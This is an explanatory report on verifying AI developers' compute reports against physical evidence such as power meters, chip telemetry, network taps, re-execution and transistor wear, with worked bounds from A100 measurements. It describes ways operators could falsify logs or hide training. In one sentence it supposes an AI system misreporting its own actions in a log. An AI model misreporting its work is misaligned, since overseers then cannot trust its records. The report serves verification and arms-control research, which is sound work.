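# Checking reports of AI computing against power draw, heat and hardware wear

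## Computing logs and the physical traces that can contradict them

Physical verification of AI computing means checking what a company or government says its AI machines did against the effects of computation on those machines and their surroundings. A working chip draws current, gives off heat and takes time to complete each task. Over months and years, its transistors age and the drives that store its data wear out. An outside party that can measure some of these effects can compare them with the official record of the machines' use. A mismatch may reveal a training run missing from the record.

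Interest in such checks comes largely from how governments regulate large AI models. The rules adopted so far start from a number that the developer calculates and reports itself.

### Reporting thresholds

That number is usually the amount of arithmetic done in training. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. The arithmetic in both is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions.

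Section 4.2 of US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on information, reports and records from companies and did not provide for measurement at the machines (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose linked machines in one data centre could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second, along with its location and total capacity. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

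President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. His own order, number 14409 of June 2026, does not use an operation count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities will determine whether the order covers it, and that the government review that follows is voluntary.

Other jurisdictions still use thresholds based on the number of operations. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, according to Rijo (2026), *Explaining frontier model*. California's Senate Bill 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fines for missing or inaccurate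 reports are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires risk frameworks and yearly independent audits of large AI companies (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

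Two 2026 papers support starting with what developers report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* defends mandated transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, adds that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state should let them report and then equip public bodies to test what they say. For computing totals, such testing hardly exists yet. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but it sets out no way to check an operation count. By January 1, 2027, however, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and one factor it must weigh is whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under them. The UN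 Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting does not replace the need for outside verification.

### The operator, the verifier and the log

Technical papers reduce the situation to two parties. The operator runs the hardware and reports on its use. The verifier is an outside party that checks the report and does not trust the operator. Some papers call the operator the "prover", including *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for inspecting chips. The declaration is the operator's statement of what work the hardware did or will do. Calling it a declaration does not imply that it is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported.

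A log is a detailed, time-stamped declaration. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) sketch what an AI company's log could contain. Each entry covers one workload and lists its type (research, inference for customers, monitoring and so on), the user who started it, the model and data involved, the kind of chip, and the GPU-hours consumed. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The first entry in their sample is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours.

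A verifier can use such a log for what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls compute accounting. The operator registers all its chip activity, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the two then work out whether enough chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm entries for 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 are left for anything else.

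The subtraction is easy, but confirming the entries is hard because a log can be false in several ways. An operator might record a training run as customer inference, so that the hours add up and only the label is wrong. It might leave the run out and record the chips as idle. It might also overstate how much computing its legitimate work needed and use the surplus for something else. The false entries could come from management, an employee, or an AI system that misreports its own actions. One check is re-execution, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware and compares the results. Re-execution tests only declared work, so to find undeclared work the verifier needs evidence that the operator did not write.

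### Two ways to sort physical evidence

Power draw, heat and timing are live signals, which a verifier can record only while the chip is working. Ageing in a chip's transistors and wear in a storage drive are accumulated traces, which build up with use and which an inspector can still examine a year later. However, an accumulated trace combines the effects of everything the device has done since it was made.

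The evidence also differs in how it reaches the verifier. Chips report their own power, temperature and utilisation through software, and these readings are called telemetry. An off-chip sensor is a meter or probe that the verifier owns and whose readings bypass the operator's chips and software. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Reading passes through the operator's hardware or software | Reading comes from the verifier's own instrument |
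|---|---|---|
| **Live signal** | Telemetry: the chip's own figures for power, temperature and utilisation | A meter on the power feed, or a thermal camera, antenna or microphone beside the rack |
| **Accumulated trace** | Wear counters: tallies of hours powered on or data written, which a drive's firmware keeps | Laboratory measurement of ageing in a chip that the verifier has removed |

Telemetry is plentiful and easy to collect because the chips already produce it, but an operator willing to falsify a log has the same motive to falsify the telemetry behind it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out that telemetry can serve as evidence against a dishonest operator only if the path from the chip to the reader resists tampering and the monitoring firmware can prove it is genuine. They find that neither safeguard exists yet. Off-chip sensors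 avoid this problem, and engineers could add them to existing data centres. In a later experiment, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe onto the auxiliary supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took almost 200,000 readings a second. His threat model assumes the operator can run anything on the chip but cannot touch the probe.

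Whoever owns the sensor, somebody still has to install the probe on the right cable and keep it there, and the operator still controls what the chip does while the probe is recording. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that engineers have yet to develop. They think on-chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, if the makers of those features can solve the security problems, including whether to trust the chip's supplier.

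### Many workloads, one trace

An electricity bill can show that a house was occupied in August, but not what the occupant did there. If the owner says the house stood empty with everything switched off, a bill for 400 kilowatt-hours shows that this is wrong. If the owner says a tenant spent the month there writing a novel, the same bill fits, but it would fit just as well if the tenant had watched television.

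An entry in a computing log implies a range of physical readings that the logged work could have produced. A reading outside that range counts against the entry, whatever actually ran, while a reading inside it is compatible with both the entry and the many other workloads that would have produced the same reading.

An arithmetic operation does not use a fixed amount of energy. Kimpson and colleagues show that the energy depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls and a power meter does not measure. Suppose a chip performs 10^20 operations at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each. It uses 100 million joules, or about 28 kilowatt-hours. Half as many operations at two picojoules each would use the same energy, so the total alone cannot distinguish the two cases. More generally, different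 workloads can produce the same power trace, so the trace alone is not enough to determine the workload.

A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly assume that the declared computation happened and ask only how much more could be hidden alongside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that tamper-detecting power meters cannot verify the internals of a computation.

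Contradicting a log is easier, but it depends on how narrowly the verifier can estimate the range of readings that honest work would produce. Hidden work that runs on top of declared work can only add to the energy total, so if the declared work ran, the suspicious readings are the high ones. If honest work of the declared kind could plausibly have used anywhere from 60 to 100 units of energy, an operator whose declared work used 60 could use up to 40 more on hidden work, and the total would still fall within the plausible range. Much of the research on power measurement is aimed at narrowing that range.

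### Detection rates and false alarms

Readings are noisy and honest workloads vary, so the verifier has to set a threshold and treat anything beyond it as suspect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the facility runs the inference it declared, and the alternative is that it has replaced inference with a training run.

Two rates measure how well such a test works. The detection rate is the share of cases with hidden work that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honestly declared cases that it flags by mistake. A stricter test catches more hidden training but also flags more honest operators.

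The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common hidden training is, as well as on the test's detection and false-alarm rates. If 20 of 1,000 recordings contain hidden training, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 honest recordings. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the test would flag about 5 honest recordings, and nearly four in five alarms would be real. When cheating is rare, reducing false alarms therefore matters more than raising the detection rate by a few points.

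Kimpson's H200 experiment shows how researchers measure these figures. He divided the current recording into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from the declared work. He then set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work would exceed it. On a different day, the test flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating text as declared and 0.1% when it was idle. These are good results, but a day contains 17,280 such windows, so a rate of 0.6% would still flag more than a hundred a day. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson therefore used overlapping windows and raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were suspect. That rule produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

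One alarm on one chip is too little to estimate a rate reliably, but if the same rate held across a site with 10,000 chips, the verifier would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier would then need a way to pool evidence across chips before sending anyone to investigate.

### How much, what kind, when and where

A log entry makes several claims at once, and each kind of evidence bears on some of them better than on others.

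A threshold such as 10^26 operations depends on how much computation ran. Total energy is the natural evidence for this, since every operation uses some. However, physical measurements reflect the operations that the hardware executed, whereas developers often count the operations that the training algorithm requires. The hardware count is higher if, for example, a run computes some values twice to save memory.

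A verifier can know what kind of computation a chip ran without knowing how much, or the reverse. The pattern of the chip's current draw may show that it was training but give little indication of how far the training got. A firm upper limit on the number of operations would not show whether they were for training or inference. Kimpson and colleagues limit their power analysis to the amount of computation, while Kimpson's H200 study covers only the kind.

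The time of the work matters when a rule has a start date or a log's entries carry time stamps. Live recordings include the time, but transistor ageing and drive wear mostly do not show when the work happened. An inspector may therefore find that a chip has worked harder than its log allows, but be unable to tell whether the extra work came before or after the rule took effect. An earlier reading of the same device would help, because any change since then must have happened between the two readings.

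Finally, a verifier has to work out which chips did the computing. A probe on one chip's power supply covers only that chip, while a meter on the building's feed covers thousands of chips along with the fans and pumps, so a small hidden job may be undetectable in the total. California's threshold counts the computing used in both the original training run and later modifications, which may take place months apart on different machines, so a verifier checking it has to follow one model across many chips. All of these measurements require the verifier to know where the machines are. Baker and colleagues treat the search for secret data centres as a separate task with its own methods, such as intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

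## Four views of what physical evidence can do

Researchers who work on checking computing logs agree that an operator's own reports are not enough, but disagree about what to check them against. Some would clamp their own meters onto the power cables. Others would secure the readings that chips already produce, or intercept the data entering and leaving a data centre and rerun samples of the work. The idea that hardware wear records past use comes from the detection of counterfeit electronics, where it has a more modest purpose.

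### Sensors that the operator never handles

The case for off-chip sensors is that the verifier can control the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could report made-up readings, or replay the telemetry of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Better statistics would not help, because forged figures can look ordinary. The operator cannot forge readings this way if they come from a probe that belongs to the verifier. The operator can still change what the chip does, but this also changes the current that the probe measures in the cable.

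A probe offers less variety than telemetry but is much faster. The built-in readings update tens of times a second, while a current probe can take millions of readings in that time. Security researchers have shown that such signals carry information, mostly by using them for attacks, such as working out the structure of a neural network from a chip's magnetic emissions. Others have used the same physics defensively, to catch hidden cryptocurrency mining. Kimpson and colleagues caution that most of this research starts from a known workload and describes the signal it gives off. A verifier has to work backwards from the signal, while the operator may be trying to mislead the verifier.

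Sensors also suit existing chips, because a clamp-on meter requires no change to the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* argues that on-chip logs, network taps and staff interviews, by contrast, all require trust in either the operator's hardware or its people. It also argues that an operator who distorts the training schedule to disguise it loses speed, learning efficiency or both, because the normal schedule makes efficient use of the chips. A verifier may therefore succeed by making hidden training less efficient, even if it cannot make hiding impossible.

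Gargiulo and Kulp accept that retrofitting a probe to each chip would require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that a real agreement would seldom allow this. Meters would more likely sit on the supply to a rack or a whole building and take about ten readings a second, roughly a million times fewer than the fastest board-level probes.

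The verifier must then decide what to compare the signal with. Kimpson distinguishes two methods. In one, the verifier runs examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, including every disguise it can think of, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier must then work on the operator's chips and against disguises the verifier did not foresee. In the other, the signature check, the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's hardware and records the permitted work as it runs there. It later flags any signal unlike these recordings. The signature check needs no examples of cheating, and to avoid being flagged, hidden training must resemble one particular declared job, which is harder than merely not looking like training.

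Scher and Thiergart described the signature check before anyone had tried it with off-chip sensors. Kimpson notes that they left open how stable a workload's signature would be over time, how finely the verifier should divide workloads into types, and whether each type would be distinctive enough to recognise. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. The verifier then doesn't need the temporary access, but recordings made on one set of chips must work for recognising workloads on another.

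Baker and colleagues treat sensors as one of six largely independent layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that one side may not trust |
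| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Secure computers check the declared work, and sensors such as power meters estimate the total it should add up to | Fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
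| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready to use | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | A state may be able to act alone | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

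Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. They expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until much more research has been done. Only the layers that depend on people could start with little preparation.

### The chip's own readings, once they are secure

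Advocates of built-in monitoring argue that if operators can tamper with a chip's readings, engineers should secure the chip.

Shavit proposed an early version in 2023 that relied on stored model weights, which reveal more than power readings. A chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would occasionally copy the weights in its memory to long-term storage. The operator would separately keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the matching transcript would produce each stored snapshot. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, because an operator that understated its stock could keep chips it had used to break the rules out of the sample.

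With the transcript, inspectors could check what data went into a model and how the developer trained it, as well as the size of the run. But the scheme works only on chips whose hardware can prove that they run the right firmware. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that signs measurements of its own activity. A meter inside the chip would count clock cycles or something similar, ideally in a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the owner's software cannot enter. The chip would sign each measurement with its own private cryptographic key. A verifier that already had the matching public key could then confirm which chip the measurement came from and that nobody had altered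 it on the way. The signed certificate might state the size of a workload or how many hours the chip had been active.

A counter next to the arithmetic units suits a rule based on operation counts because it avoids the guesswork of converting joules into operations. However, a valid signature shows only where a number came from. If the operator has interfered with the meter, the chip will sign a wrong number. O'Gara and colleagues list such tampering among the likely attacks, along with splitting work across several data centres. They also warn that an operator could report accurately on some chips and omit the rest, so the verifier needs a separate way to establish which chips took part in a run.

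*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that existing chips already measure enough to detect hidden training. The method uses nine readings that every recent Nvidia data-centre chip provides, taken once a second. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip, whereas a detailed profiling tool can add 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. The readings also expose no weights, data or code, which matters to companies that would resist a more intrusive inspection.

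Rahman and Tajdari's main physical argument concerns energy. Both inference and training run a model forwards, from input to output, but training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. They argue that an operator can spread this extra computation over time or train less, but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

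The ratio holds for equal amounts of text, but a verifier may not know how much text the chip processed. Training on one million words can use about the same energy as running inference on three million. The energy argument therefore supports the patterns a classifier looks for but cannot replace them.

Rahman and Tajdari say that if the suspect is an operator that owns the machines, their approach needs the two safeguards that telemetry still lacks: a tamper-resistant path for the readings and monitoring software that can prove it is genuine. They add that the chip must sign the readings, with protection against the replay of old ones. Once these conditions are met, they say, the remaining problem is hardware security rather than machine learning. The conditions matter less if the suspect is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the company controls the underlying system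 and can read the counters itself. A government that trusts the company could therefore use such monitoring sooner.

### Network traffic and re-execution

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume a harder opponent, a state with ample resources and a strong reason to cheat. They think classifying a chip's work by its power consumption would probably be difficult against such an operator but could still be feasible, especially if the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's code. The verifier could then run that code and collect correctly labelled recordings of the work it will later have to recognise. Kimpson's signature check depends on similar access.

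They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the words of a chatbot's answers but not the gradients, the much larger sets of weight adjustments that chips exchange when they train a model together. The verifier would then have less need to recognise training, because the groups could not efficiently work together on a large training run.

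Cankaya raises a different objection in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects that even accurate totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the split between training and inference, will not be enough to expose covert AI development. He is considering agreements that would allow only approved models and forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to catch would be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The same model would run on the same chips, so power measurements would provide very little evidence of the violation.

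Cankaya would instead use taps on the fibre-optic links to copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps would reduce each batch to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data centre. Computers there would confirm that the data fits the hash, rerun the declared work and compare the result with the recorded output. The operator would have to record details such as the software version and the number of requests handled together, because these affect how a chip rounds its results.

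Random sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided that a check never misses a false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the data centre produces a million records or a billion.

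But the verifier can sample only what the taps recorded. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a design for such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They say that taps on a data centre's outside links would stop the operator from secretly extracting the results of undeclared work, though the taps would not directly stop the work itself. This works only if the operator has no other way to send data out, which physical measurement could help check. Cankaya's working paper includes radio and acoustic sensors around the servers, which would detect data leaking past the taps but would not measure the computation.

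The design also addresses the objection that taps require trust in the operator's hardware. Optical splitters, which are simple enough for both sides to inspect, would let each side see exactly what the other receives, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. So far it is only a proposal, which estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

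### Compute accounting

Because re-execution covers only declared jobs, the verifier still needs compute accounting to show that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

The share of chip-hours a verifier must account for depends on the rule and on the size of the site. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the verifier must account for about 92% of them to rule out a run of that size. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure rises to about 99%. A classifier that mislabels one hour in twenty is too inaccurate to show that 99% of the hours are accounted for, and Scher and Thiergart warn that most classification methods would make the argument far from simple.

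Another difficulty is padding, where a declared job uses more chip time than it needs. If the log shows 1,000 chip-hours for a job that an efficient operator could finish in 700, the other 300 are available for something else, even though the job was real and its result correct. The verifier therefore has to know how fast the work could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power the work should have drawn. Cankaya proposes comparing the output of the declared jobs with a simulation of how fully they occupied each chip's memory and arithmetic units.

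The accounting must also cover more than one site. Scher and Thiergart point out that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so amounts of unaccounted-for computing that look harmless at each site may add up to a violation. The re-execution requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart describe as "a tall order".

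### Wear as a record of past use

Meters, secured chips and network taps have to be in place before the work begins, so for chips that ran before anyone installed a monitor, wear may be the only physical evidence left. Transistors age whenever a chip runs, faster at high voltage and temperature, and aged transistors switch more slowly. Some of this slowing fades when the chip rests, but an operator cannot delete the remainder as it could delete a log file.

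Researchers who study chip wear as evidence of past use are mostly interested in fraud in the parts trade, where recyclers remove chips from discarded circuit boards and sell them as new. If a suspect chip is slower than unused chips of the same model, or shows other signs of age, the buyer has reason to think it has been used. The researchers claim to detect previous use and sometimes to estimate roughly how long it lasted, but not to identify the programs the chip ran.

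A buyer needs to find out whether a chip has been used, but an AI verifier already knows this, because every chip in a working data centre has been used and the operator does not deny it. The verifier needs to know whether a chip has run for, say, 9,000 hours when its log shows 6,000, and what it did in the unlogged 3,000.

No published proposal for AI governance appears to rely on hardware wear. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, none of which covers wear. The categories for checking known chips include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip and off-chip mechanisms, and rerunning declared work. Those for finding hidden facilities include satellites and power monitoring. The survey could have missed an exception, because Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar measures and excluded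 proposals that introduced only one measure. But wear is also absent from Baker and colleagues' six layers, the four mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues describe, and Cankaya's methods for capturing evidence. The nearest equivalent is the signed count of active hours that O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Like wear, it would accumulate over a chip's life, but it would come from a meter rather than from the ageing of the transistors.

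### Questions on which the views part

The camps overlap. Gabriel Kulp, for instance, co-wrote both the current-probe study with Gargiulo and the paper on chips that sign their own measurements. The disagreements are easier to see question by question.

Even supporters of off-chip sensors doubt how well these sensors can measure the amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden. Signed counters would measure the amount more directly, and re-execution would add it up job by job. Estimating it from wear would require two uncertain conversions, from ageing to hours of use and from hours to operations.

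Electrical measurements are more promising for identifying the kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari all think that training differs from inference in ways that an operator will struggle to conceal. A verifier checking a rule about training runs may only need to tell the two apart. Under the agreements Cankaya discusses, the verifier would also need to know which model ran and for what purpose, which requires access to the data.

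Records also differ in how far back they reach. A verifier must take live readings at the time of the computation. Wear builds up from the chip's first day but doesn't show when the computing happened. Hashes fall between the two, since they stay useful for as long as the operator keeps the matching data. An operator that cannot produce that data fails the check.

Each approach also gives the operator a different way to cheat. A verifier using a probe must guard the cable and account for disguised work, while one using secured telemetry must trust the chip and everyone who helped make it. Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever have that trust. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

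A failed check does not prove cheating, because it can also result from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or from faulty evaluation software. Cankaya argues that the threat of detection won't deter operators if they can always blame a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. He proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that must end in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves open what those inquiries should involve, which he regards as partly a political matter.

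## How much computation a power or timing measurement can rule out

To compare a power meter's reading in joules with a legal threshold set in operations, a verifier has to know how much energy each operation used.

### From watts to operations

A chip's logic consists of billions of tiny electrical switches. Each time a switch changes state, the chip has to charge or discharge it, which takes a little energy. The chip also uses power that does not depend on switching, partly because current leaks through its transistors. The standard equation for a chip's power adds the two parts:

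P = αCV²f + P_static

C is the capacitance of the logic, or the charge it holds per volt. The activity factor α is the share of that capacitance that switches in one clock cycle. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues rewrite the equation in terms of operations. A chip that completes n operations per cycle performs F = nf operations a second. Substituting F/n for f gives:

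P = eF + P₀, where e = α(C/n)V²

Here e is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, which covers static power, cooling and all other power not used for arithmetic. The energy used over any period is the average energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. The clock frequency cancels out of e, so performing the same operations faster does not by itself increase the energy each one uses. In practice, however, a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

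A verifier who knew e and P₀ could predict the energy from the number of operations. But one energy reading does not determine the number of operations when the average energy per operation and the overhead are also unknown. A better meter would not help, since Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect one.

If the operator could vary e and P₀ freely from moment to moment, a detailed power trace would reveal no more about the number of operations than the total energy does. An operator of real chips has less freedom, for example because a chip's power can rise only at a limited rate. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled such restrictions could learn more from the trace.

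Power is a poor guide to the amount of computation even when nobody is cheating. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU, varying the batch size (the number of text samples the chip processes together) from 1 to 128. Raising it from 1 to 128 increased the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieved 36- to 72-fold, but increased power by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. On Nvidia's A100, the share rose from 0.4% to 28.1% and the power from 189 to 307 watts, so each useful operation took roughly a fortieth of the energy.

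With a batch of one, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time because data arrives too slowly from memory, but the chip still draws power. A verifier who applied the large-batch energy per operation to such a chip would greatly overestimate how much training it had done.

### Energy and time limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues therefore ask only how much undeclared work a machine could have done without using enough energy to raise suspicion. Their hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the measurement cannot rule out, divided by the total work the machine could have done in the same period in its declared number format.

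Energy sets one limit. Suppose the declared work consists of N operations, and honest work of that kind costs between e_lo and e_hi per operation. The highest total the verifier must accept as honest is e_hi × N plus the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work really cost e_lo per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference between the two totals could have paid for hidden work. Dividing that difference by e_hid, the lowest cost of a hidden operation, gives the largest number of hidden operations that the energy reading allows:

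[(e_hi − e_lo) × N + ΔE₀] / e_hid

ΔE₀ is the width of the overhead range in joules. To turn the result into a fraction of the machine's capacity, let h be the share of that capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy limit then becomes a straight line:

energy limit = sh + b

The slope s is (e_hi − e_lo)/e_hid. The constant b is the width of the overhead range in watts, divided by the product of e_hid and the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The limit rises with h because every declared operation adds uncertainty to the total.

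The machine's speed sets another limit. Declared work that takes up a share h of the capacity needs at least that share of the time, so at most 1 − h is left. Hidden work may run in a faster number format than the declared work. If γ is the ratio of the two peak speeds, then:

capacity limit = γ(1 − h)

An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations, so γ is 2 for 8-bit work hidden alongside 16-bit work.

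Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. On a nearly idle machine there is plenty of time but little declared work to explain extra energy. On a fully occupied machine the energy limit is loose, but there is no time left. The worst case for the verifier lies where the two lines cross, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and there:

β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

The verifier has to assume this worst case because the operator decides how much declared work to run.

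### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy use of an A100 with 80 GB of memory to get values for the formula. They ran matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in AI training, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The matrix sizes determine the exact number of arithmetic operations, so they could divide the measured energy by that number.

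| What varies | Highest cost per operation divided by lowest | Range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (precision) | 13.5 | 32-bit fractions down to 8-bit integers |
| Data values | 1.88 | Bits that change constantly down to all zeros |
| Memory location | 1.04 | Data fetched from main memory or kept in the chip's cache |
| Voltage | About 1.5 | An estimate, because the platform did not allow control of the clock |

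The three measured factors multiply to 26.5. Combinations of them used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. That ratio of 24.8 is close to 26.5, so the factors act almost independently.

Data values affect power draw because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier A100 test in which the same matrix multiplication drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower. The random values therefore took about 1.74 times as much energy per operation, close to the 1.88 in the table. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) hypothesizes that random inputs flip more bits from one clock cycle to the next.

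The memory factor is small because a matrix multiplication reuses each number many times once it has reached the chip. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger factor for workloads that depend heavily on main memory.

The 25 overhead readings, taken while the chip was not computing, ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error at each end widened this 33.3-watt range to 41.2 watts.

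Kimpson and colleagues then measured the energy used by an extra operation by adding known amounts of work to a ten-second period. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules in 8-bit format and 0.77 in 16-bit format. These figures are lower than the average energy per operation because the average includes the baseline power that the chip draws with or without the extra work. To be cautious, they used the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76.

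Their headline case assumes that the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. That removes the largest factor in the table and leaves a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation. If the hidden work runs in 8-bit format, the formula gives:

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 watts/(0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

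The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity.

| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

A β above 1 means that the number of hidden operations the meter cannot rule out is larger than the number the machine could perform by working the whole period in the declared format. This is possible because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, β falls to 0.66, so the meter still cannot rule out hidden work equal to about two thirds of what the machine could do in that format over the period. Kimpson and colleagues consider 16-bit numbers much more likely in secret frontier training, because they do not regard 8-bit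 integer training as viable for frontier models.

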